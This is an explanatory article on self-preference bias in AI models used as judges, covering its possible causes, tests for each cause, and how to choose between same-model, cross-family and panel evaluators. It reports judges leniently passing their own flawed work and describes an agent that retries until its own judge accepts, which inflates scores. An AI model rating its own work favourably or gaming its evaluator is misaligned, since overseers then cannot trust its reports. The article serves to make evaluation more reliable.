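Models have habits of phrasing and layout, so an evaluator might pick out its own text and score it higher for that reason. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of 2,000 news articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and answered two questions in separate prompts: which one it had written, and which one was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the GPT models. GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries by a wider margin than people did. (Human raters chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%.)

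The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly in a straight line with recognition, even on articles from a different news source. Better writing didn't explain the rise, because evaluators on average slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before fine-tuning.

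This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. The recognition and preference questions both show the model the same pair of summaries and ask it to choose one, so a model trained to choose its own summary for one question may also do so for the other. The control experiments fit that explanation. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated properties of the text, such as length or number of vowels, and these models' scores fell on the same line. If a model trained on length keeps choosing by length whatever the question, its two scores will rise and fall together even if it doesn't recognize its own text. Panickssery and colleagues took the controls as evidence against side effects of training, but conceded that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

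The 2026 reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues raised doubts about the original finding of self-preference. GPT-4 picked its own worse summary over a better one 49% of the time on one set of articles and 47% on the other. But it picked other models' worse summaries 67% and 70% of the time, so its votes didn't favour its own. The other models were newer, though, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The reanalysis covered only the original GPT models, so the link between recognition and preference after fine-tuning still stands. But it's unclear whether ordinary GPT-4 had much self-preference for recognition to explain.

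Some newer evidence comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written outputs that were in fact theirs. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, judges that claimed their own failed programs wrongly passed them 1.88 times as often as failed programs from unrelated models. When they didn't claim the programs, the ratio was 0.72. On IFEval, which tests simple writing instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart. These figures pool all nine judges, so a judge that claims nearly everything counts almost entirely towards the ratios for claimed outputs. A judge may also claim a program because the code looks right to it, and pass the program for the same reason.

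One way to test for recognition is to show the evaluator pairs of outputs for the same task and ask which one it wrote. Each pair needs to be shown in both orders, because position can affect the choice more than anything else. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Pairs also work better than single outputs. GPT-4 almost never identified a summary as its own when it was shown one at a time, even if it had written it. If accuracy is near 50%, recognition is an unlikely cause of the preference. If accuracy is well above 50%, the next step is to have a third model reword the evaluator's outputs, confirm that the evaluator no longer recognises them, and check whether the preference has fallen too.

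### Familiar wording

An evaluator could favour its own text without recognising it, because the text is the kind it would be likely to write. The usual measure of this is perplexity. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the perplexity of a text with N tokens is

**perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given everything before it)]**

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 1/0.25 = 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model gave high probabilities.

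*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) looked for self-preference in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a collection in which people had compared answers by two LLMs. Eight of the models in the collection judged the answers without seeing which model had written them. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest of any judge. Some of the gap would appear even without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the remaining 12% probably include many near-ties and careless verdicts, with which a fair judge would often disagree.

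Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they couldn't test their proposed cause on the judge that showed the strongest bias. For the other six judges, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and calculated how often each answer won. Four of the judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. The researchers conclude that judges prefer familiar text in general, and prefer their own because it is familiar.

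In Wataoka and colleagues' study, the judge oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable answers more than people did, yet underrated its own answers, so familiarity evidently isn't always enough to produce self-preference. The study also didn't change the wording of an answer while keeping its content, so something else could both lower the perplexity and raise the score. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. If so, part of the effect would come from the judge's lack of competence.

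A better comparison is between outputs that are about equally familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* approximates this by comparing only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. In this group, judges wrongly passed their own failures 0.94 times as often as other models' failures on IFEval and 1.03 times as often on HealthBench, where they had shown little preference anyway. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was still 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiar wording therefore probably doesn't explain all of the judges' leniency towards their own programs. However, a quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may have been the most familiar ones in it.

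*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues against familiarity altogether. Its ten models didn't write anything. Each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections of all ten. The selections still differed by model, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Each judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet there was no significant self-preference on average once the analysis controlled for quality. But this design removed the model's own wording, which is what the perplexity hypothesis holds responsible. If that hypothesis is right, the bias should disappear under these conditions, so the result fits it equally well. (The average also hides a good deal of variation. Individual judges differed in how they treated their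 own selections, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point on a seven-point scale.)

With an open-weight evaluator, a developer can calculate the perplexity of each output, then compare the scores the evaluator gives its own outputs with those it gives other outputs of matching perplexity, quality and length. Length should match because the ratio can vary with it. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the judges' shortest programs and 5.32 for their longest. If the evaluator's probabilities aren't available, the developer can instead have a third model reword the evaluator's outputs and the evaluator's model reword the others. If the evaluator then favours the outputs its own model reworded, the cause is either familiarity or recognition. Rewording can't separate the two, but a developer who plans to reword all outputs before scoring them doesn't need to.

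### Shared mistakes

An evaluator that solves the task again will accept any mistake it repeats, regardless of where the answer came from. This is easily mistaken for favouritism, but it isn't self-preference in the strict sense.

When GPT-5 judges programs, it is hard to separate favouritism from a failure to see its own bugs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* reports that GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench's hidden tests but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The gap stayed large on tests that GPT-5 and another model had both failed. On those tests, GPT-5 passed its own program about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as gpt-oss-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each ratio comes from only 209 to 247 shared failures, and the confidence intervals together run from 3 to 39. Favouritism could explain these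 ratios, but two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5 may be able to see only the other model's.

Shared mistakes aren't limited to a model and its copy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. They call it CAPA. For multiple-choice questions with n options, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. Then

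**observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)**

**expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)**

**CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The raw agreement rate would be misleading because two very accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

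Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and give one definite answer to each. If their answers were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.65 of the questions. If they actually agree on 86%, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. They can both be right on at most 80% of questions, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 6%. That is at least 30% of each model's mistakes, compared with 5% for unrelated models. If one model judges the other by comparing answers, it will accept at least 30% of the other's mistakes.

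Goel and colleagues tested 9 models as judges of 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is justified, since capable judges resemble other accurate models, whose answers are more often right. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found lower correlations, between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and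 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%).

These correlations don't prove that shared mistakes were the cause. Models that give similar answers may also write similarly, and the judges scored full text, so they may have been responding to style. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't fully measure the quality of the free-text answers.

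Substituting another model's answer tests the cause more directly. The test uses questions that the actor got wrong and for which another model gave the *same* wrong final answer. If the evaluator accepts both models' answers equally often, it is making the same mistake as the actor, but if it accepts its own more often, it is responding to something else, such as the wording or the line of reasoning. When no other model gave the same wrong answer, the tester can show the evaluator the correct answer and ask it to score the actor's answer again. If it now rejects that answer, it probably didn't know before that the answer was wrong.

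### Stated authorship

Some prompts identify who did the work, with phrases such as "review your previous answer". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* measured the effect of such statements in a second experiment with the story selections. For each of the ten judges, it paired 40 of the judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. The judge then scored every selection twice, once labelled as its own and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

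The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the other label, whether or not the label was true. Who had really made the selection had no significant effect on the score, partly because the pairs consisted of selections that the judge had already scored alike.

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

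The effect was smaller on more realistic work. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style. The "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The 2024 experiment on news summaries also had mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2.

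These results are broadly consistent with the weak effect that Khullar and colleagues found for code, which was typically less than half a point out of ten. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is about 5%. An effect this size matters in a close ranking, but it is much smaller than the shifts in individual ratings that a shared conversation can cause.

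To test whether labels cause a self-preference, the model can score the same outputs labelled as its own, labelled as another model's, and unlabelled. Any difference in scores must come from the label, since nothing else has changed. Model names in file paths, signatures in commit messages and a system prompt that describes the evaluator as reviewing its own work also count as labels, though indirect ones.

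### A shared conversation

The best evidence for any of the five causes is the experiment by Khullar and colleagues on code patches, because it changed where the patch appeared but not the patch itself. They used the same rating scale throughout and chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. AUROC (how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones) was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn after writing the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn.

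The position of the patch wasn't enough to cause this. When the researchers inserted patches by GPT-5 into the conversation as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written them, the AUROC of Claude's ratings stayed at 0.99. Across other combinations of models, ratings also rose most when the rater had written the patch itself. The effect seems to require that the model both produced the work and sees it in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues compare this to a commitment that affects later judgment, but they haven't identified the mechanism inside the model.

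A test for self-preference has to use the actor's own outputs. In this experiment, a fixed set of patches by other models would have given an AUROC of 0.99 in either format, and the developer would have concluded that a follow-up question in the same conversation was safe. The developer can instead ask for a score in the conversation where the actor did the work, then paste the output into a new conversation and ask for a score there. The new conversation needs the same task description, files and scoring instructions, or the scores may differ because the evaluator is missing information. The developer should also compare correct and incorrect outputs separately, since the ratings rose mainly for failing patches.

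### Matching the tests to the causes

Removing labels and opening a fresh conversation should come first because they take little effort, and both are worth keeping permanently whatever the results. If a preference remains, rewording the output shows whether the preference depends on the output's wording. Substituting another model's work shows whether the evaluator would make the same error about it.

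Rewording can raise or lower the score of any output, so the other models' outputs need the same treatment. The part of the change that concerns self-preference is

**(own score before − own score after) − (others' score before − others' score after)**

If rewording lowers the evaluator's average score for its own outputs from 7.9 to 7.3 and for other models' outputs from 7.2 to 7.0, it reduces the self-preference by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. A small test may not detect a reduction of this size. If the change in score varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error is about ±0.4 points with 100 outputs in each group and about ±0.2 with 400. The reworded outputs also need checking for changes in substance, for example by running the tests again, because a third model may correct a mistake while rewording it.

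| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Does a different evaluator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ask which output it wrote, then reword | Recognition and preference both fall | Yes, for the most part |
| Familiar wording | Reword, or compare outputs of equal perplexity | The favour moves with the wording | Only if the new model finds the text less familiar |
| Shared mistakes | Substitute another model's output with the same wrong answer | It accepts both equally often | Only if the new model doesn't make the same mistakes |
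| Stated authorship | Remove the labels, or swap them | The scores follow the label | No, but removing the label does |
| Shared conversation | Score the output again in a fresh conversation | Wrong outputs get lower ratings | Yes, but so does a fresh conversation |

Switching to a different evaluator is a poor remedy for a self-preference caused by stated authorship. The new evaluator would no longer see work labelled as its own, but eight of the ten judges in the label study gave work a lower score when it was labelled as another language model's. An outside evaluator given that label may be too harsh instead of too lenient.

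Familiar wording and shared mistakes can both still affect scores when the evaluator comes from a different developer, because models from different developers aren't independent. They learn from much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of others. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. This makes it harder to find a suitable outside evaluator, since the models strong enough to judge a strong model's work are also the most likely to share its mistakes. The study covers models from early 2025 and before, so it's uncertain how much the mistakes of current models overlap.

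If substitution shows that shared mistakes are the main cause, a new evaluator should be tested on the actor's known errors before it replaces the old one. Errors that both evaluators accept need a check that doesn't depend on a model solving the task again, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code or a person who knows the subject.

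## Choosing between the same model, another model and a panel

Once a developer knows how competent an evaluator is and how much it favours its own work, they must still choose what does the scoring. The usual candidates are the actor's own model in a fresh conversation, a model from another family, and a panel. They guard against different errors, and an error that makes a ranking unreliable may hardly matter when the score is only used to decide whether the actor should try again.

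### The case for the same model

In *Can I use the same model* (2025), an entry in hamel.dev's evaluation FAQ, the engineer Hamel Husain argues that the same model can usually do a task and judge the output. His first reason is that judging is a different task, since each judge he recommends makes one narrow yes/no decision. His second is that the judge's agreement with human labels is what ultimately matters. He advises developers to measure the judge's true positive and true negative rates on labelled outputs that weren't used to develop it, and to consider another model only if agreement stays poor. He doesn't recommend adding a new provider by default because doing so can take real effort in some organisations.

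The second reason is stronger. Favouritism and ignorance both produce wrong verdicts, and a TNR measured on the actor's own outputs includes errors from both causes. If an evaluator rejects 95% of the actor's bad outputs, it hardly matters that it would have rejected 98% of another model's. The first reason is weaker because a narrow question doesn't give the model knowledge it lacked when it did the work. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, even though every question was a yes/no question about a single test.

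Husain also advises starting with the most capable judge available and reducing the cost later. If the model doing the task is already the most capable one, following this advice means using it as the judge too.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that an evaluator's strength can matter far more than its model family. Eight models converted 20 software projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Coding agents then had an hour each to find something that the original project did and the converted one didn't. Changing the model behind these agents changed the rate at which they found a fault by about 30 points, while changing the prompt or the effort setting changed it by about 2. The agents found faults in 33.9% of cases when the work came from their own family and 34.3% when it came from another. However, they had little opportunity for favouritism, because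 a fault counted only if a test passed on the original and failed on the conversion. An agent could be lenient only by searching less thoroughly.

In an earlier stage of the same benchmark, gpt-5.6-sol judged whether each project had really switched to the new technology, although it was also one of the eight contestants. The researchers made the kind of check that Husain recommends, comparing its verdicts with human ones on 156 runs. It accepted 75 of the 89 runs that humans accepted and rejected 65 of the other 67, so its TPR was 84% and its TNR 97%. With only two wrong acceptances, there was little room for leniency towards its own work. But its 14 wrong rejections could still have favoured it if most were of other models' runs, and the pooled figures don't show whose runs they were.

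### The case for another family

When an actor and its evaluator make the same mistake, the score doesn't reveal it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote software for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load, and checked it with their own tests. In 71 cases, 28.5% of the failed submissions in the analysis, the program and the model's reference calculations contained the same error or unchecked assumption. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter in both its program and the results that its tests expected. If a second model had interpreted the parameter correctly, its results would not have matched the program's, and someone could have investigated the difference.

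The judge's independence matters most when the score compares vendors, because any favouritism then helps only one side. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a method for choosing a model for a particular business application, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) recommend that such comparisons use a judge from a different family than the model under test. They admit that their own chatbot tests break this rule, since the judge comes from the same family as one of the models they compare.

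In everyday code review, the advantage of using another model is less clear. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an OpenAI plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude Code send work to Codex for review, as well as two recent experiments with mixed results. In one, with 116 tasks, the outcome depended on whether Claude reviewed Codex's work or the reverse, and some answers got worse after review. In the other, a reviewer from another model and a fresh session of the same model found partly different sets of planted errors. This suggests using both reviewers if the budget allows, rather than replacing the same-model reviewer with the outside one.

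### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. Their main results cover 21 models in four groups: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its group, and those of models in other groups. They compared these arrangements by verifier gain, which is the success rate among accepted answers minus the success rate among all answers.

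The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked another model in the same family, and largest across families. Better problem-solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than worse ones did, but they were more useful for checking other families' answers. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, though the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models still gained something from it.

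The small gain for strong reasoning models fits the hypothesis that they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found further support for it by comparing Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. This training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. After it, the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from checking their own work. The models, especially Qwen3, gained more from checking other families' answers.

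Family only roughly indicates how differently two models work, so the researchers also measured similarity directly. They used a text-embedding model to turn each solution into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of similar texts, and averaged the similarity of two models' solutions over all problems. They compared 24 pairs of models within families and 108 across them. In both groups, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from actors whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, greater similarity also went with a lower gain. A developer can calculate this similarity without labels, so it is an easy way to shortlist outside evaluators. However, it also picks up length and style, and two strong models may resemble each other because both are usually right.

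Developers can't quite tell from these results who should judge a particular actor. Lu and colleagues averaged the results by evaluator, so a strong model's score for self-checking comes from a strong actor, while its score for checking other families comes from a mixture of strong and weak ones. Verifier gain can't exceed the actor's failure rate, so a strong actor leaves less room for improvement. An evaluator with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 for every actor has a gain of 9 points on an actor that succeeds 85% of the time and 25 points on one that succeeds half the time. If the stronger actor were the evaluator itself, the evaluator would appear to be worse at checking itself even without any bias.

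The share of wrong answers that evaluators accept doesn't have this arithmetical problem, and it also rose for a model's own work as the model got stronger. But *Variation in Verification* found that a strong actor's errors are harder for any evaluator to catch. The model families were not fully separate either. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so some pairs counted as unrelated share an ancestor, which probably makes the advantage of a truly unrelated evaluator look smaller. The safest use of the study is as a reason to run the same comparison on one's own actor, by having several evaluators judge a fixed set of its outputs and comparing the gains.

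### The case for a panel

A panel averages out the quirks of its members. If one judge on a panel of five gives its own model an extra point, the average rises by only 0.2, and a strict judge offsets a generous one. People who use panels also hope that models from different developers make different mistakes, so that a majority vote corrects most of them.

The second benefit is much smaller than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many fully independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

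**effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]**

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when φ is 0, and to only one when φ is 1. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five were already equivalent to about 2, and adding more similar judges could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

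The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and identifying them required human labels. The average member was right on only about 67.5% of the first dataset, so for a developer without labels, the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. Developers with labels are usually better off choosing the best single judge.

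Using different models as judges helps, but they still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models, so a near-copy is a worse second opinion than another model. The same limit appeared earlier in programming, where a committee of judges from five model families reduced GPT-5's leniency towards its own failures but did not remove it.

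Panels also take more time and money. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer 420 questions and judge one another's answers. Answering took 35 minutes, while one full round of judging under the main conditions took almost four hours. Grynets and colleagues found that 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the database conversion they assessed.

### Rotating the judges

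*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gets much of a panel's benefit while using only one judge per answer. It shuffles the tasks and then assigns the judges in turn. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on through the list, which then repeats. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so each judge's tendency to score high or low has equal weight in an actor's average, just as it would if every judge scored every answer.

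The advantage follows from the sources of random variation in an actor's average score. Let G be the variance between different answers by the same actor to the same task, J the variance between judges' average scores, and E the remaining variance. With n tasks, B judge calls per task and K judges in the panel, the variance of the average, apart from the part that comes from the choice of tasks, is

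**every judge scores every answer: (K × G + E) / (n × B)**

**a random judge scores each answer: (G + J + E) / (n × B)**

**judges rotate: (G + E) / (n × B)**

With five calls per task, the first method scores one answer five times, while rotation scores five answers once each. The random method also covers five answers, but some judges score more of them than others by chance, so part of J remains. Zhu and colleagues estimated G, J and E at 0.27, 0.95 and 1.49 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 everyday conversations scored from 1 to 10. The numerators of the three formulas are about 2.8, 2.7 and 1.75, so rotation reduces the variance by more than a third.

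A single fixed judge is worse than random judges, rotating judges or having every judge score every answer, because its generosity or strictness stays in the average however many answers it scores. The experiment had five models, each of which both answered and judged. With five calls per task on MT-Bench, one fixed judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 33% for random judges, 27% when every judge scored every answer, and 20% for rotation. With 50 calls, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation and stayed at about half for the fixed judge.

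The same experiment can be used to estimate each judge's bias, defined as the judge's average score for a model minus the panel's average for that model. The second benchmark, MindEval, has 50 simulated mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. The figures below are calculated from the published average scores.

| Judge | MT-Bench, own work | MT-Bench, average for others | MindEval, own work | MindEval, average for others |
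|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.89 | −0.55 | +0.78 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.85 | +0.51 | +0.89 | +0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.05 | −0.82 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.13 | +0.69 | +0.06 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.09 | −0.51 | +0.41 | −0.59 |

Every judge scored itself more generously than it scored the others on both benchmarks, but not always for the same reason. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first on MT-Bench, although the panel ranked it last, and Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of self-preference. But Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, and a judge that scores everything at about 8 will overrate the weakest model, which in this case was Qwen.

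Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MindEval is a better case. It spread its scores widely and scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash, which used about as much of the scale, scored Claude 0.77 points above GPT-5.2. The difference of 0.68 points is about 17% of the scale, more than in any of the studies compared earlier, although it comes from a comparison with only one other judge. The difference did not affect first place, since three of the other four judges also ranked Claude first.

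Rotation reproduces the panel's average, including any bias in it. On MT-Bench, the panel scored Gemini 3 Flash only 0.03 points higher than GPT-5.2. The other three judges scored Gemini 0.16 points higher, and Gemini scored itself 0.17 points higher. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points higher than Gemini, which accounts for nearly all of the drop from 0.16 to 0.03. With a slightly larger bias, GPT-5.2 would have wrongly come out ahead, and rotation would have reproduced that error more reliably than the other methods.

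The obvious remedy is to leave out every model's score for itself, as Margalit and colleagues do. In a small panel this causes a problem, because each model is then scored by a different set of judges. Leaving out the self-scores on MT-Bench would move Gemini from first place to third, mainly because Gemini gave higher scores overall than any other judge, and every model except Gemini would keep those scores. Evaluators should compare two models using only the other judges, or first put all the judges' scores on a common scale. In Margalit and colleagues' panel of 12 judges, rescaling moved no model by more than two places and left the top five unchanged.

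### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Actor A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and its rival R on 72%. The developer can have A judge both actors, or use a weaker or a stronger model from another family. A has a TPR of 0.97 and a TNR of 0.55 when judging its own work, and a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 when judging R's. The weaker outside model has a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.60 on both actors' work, and the stronger one has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 on both.

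The pass-rate identity gives the score each evaluator would report. When A judges itself, for example, the score is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 81.4%.

| Evaluator | Reported for A | Reported for R | Share of A's accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.4% | 74.0% | 83% |
| Weaker outsider | 71.5% | 72.4% | 83% |
| Stronger outsider | 72.5% | 74.0% | 92% |

With A as the evaluator, A appears to lead by more than 7 points, though it is actually 2 points behind. The weaker outsider gets the order right but shrinks the gap to 0.9 points, because its TPR + TNR − 1 is only 0.45. A smaller gap takes more data to detect. If each actor is tested on a separate sample of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is √[(a(1 − a) + r(1 − r)) / n], where a and r are the reported pass rates. For the gap to equal two standard errors, a perfect evaluator needs about 4,100 tasks per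 actor and the weaker outsider about 20,000. Even then, chance would push the measured gap below two standard errors about half the time.

The assumption that the weaker outsider treats both actors alike is also generous. Its errors may differ between them without favouritism, for example because A's mistakes are subtler than R's. If its TNR were 0.55 on A's work and 0.60 on R's, it would score A at 73.0% and R at 72.4%, which is again the wrong order. A 3-point difference in TNR is enough to produce a tie. A labelled sample with 200 wrong outputs per actor can't rule out a difference that small, because its margin of error at this TNR is about 7 points.

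The weaker outsider has no advantage over A as a filter for A's outputs. With either filter, 83% of the accepted outputs are correct, but the outsider rejects 15% of the correct outputs and A rejects only 3%. The stronger outsider raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct to 92% and rejects 5% of the correct ones, so it is the best choice for both filtering and ranking. When no stronger model exists, a developer might use A for filtering and the weaker outsider for ranking.

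A panel of all three judges would still wrongly rank A above R. The average of their reported pass rates is 75.1% for A and 73.5% for R, because A's error in its own favour is much larger than the small, correct leads that the other two judges give R. Removing A from the panel helps more than adding judges.

### One judge for several versions, or each model judging itself

Developers often want to know whether a new prompt or tool improved an agent. If the same model judges the old and new versions, it may overrate both, but a constant bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose A's success rate rises from 70% to 75% and its error rates as its own judge stay the same. The reported rate rises from 81.4% to 84.0%. This correctly shows an improvement, but of 2.6 points instead of 5, because the true difference is multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.52. For this purpose,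 A is a slightly better judge than the weaker outsider.

The bias has to be constant, and some changes to the agent alter it. A new prompt might make the agent write in a style that the judge likes. The most serious case is a version of the agent that runs the judge on its own work and retries until the judge accepts it. If the judge gives the same output the same verdict each time, nearly every output will pass when the developer scores it. The reported rate would then approach 100%, while the true rate in the example would approach 83%.

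The judge also has to stay fixed. If a team switches both its agent and its judge to a new model, the change in score combines the change in the agent with the change in the judge's strictness.

Because of the same problem, scores are not comparable when each model judges its own work. If R judged its own work with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70, its score would be 76.8%, lower than A's 81.4%, even though R is the better model.

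Margalit and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and have known answers. Across 12 models, the average score a model received from the others had a correlation of 0.90 with its actual accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the score it gave itself. Favouritism may not explain all of the difference, because each self-score comes from a single judge with its own level of strictness, whereas a peer score averages eleven judges and so has less noise. Favouritism and noise are both good reasons not to rank models by their self-scores.

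### A choice for each use of the score

To measure a system's absolute performance, a developer should choose the evaluator with the best true positive and true negative rates on a labelled sample of that system's outputs, regardless of model family. Husain's argument applies most directly here, and the model that did the task is a reasonable one to try first. A panel is a poor substitute for labels, because the average of several judges' standards may still be too high or too low.

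Judges that rank actors from different developers should come from outside the actors' model families and have similar error rates for all the leading actors. Rotating two or three capable judges is better than using one, and each judge should score the same tasks for every actor. If all the capable judges are also being ranked, judges from outside both actors' families should compare each pair. A single fixed judge, which can be the actor's original model, is enough to compare versions of one agent, as long as the new version doesn't use that judge to improve its answers.

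When a judge is used to accept or reject single outputs, the TNR matters most, so the strongest evaluator available is the best choice. If two are equally strong, the better one is from a different family than the model that produced the output. Rotating judges doesn't help, because an output's acceptance would depend on which judge happened to score it. Asking the same judge again removes only the random part of its errors, but this can still be worth paying for. Grynets and colleagues found that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

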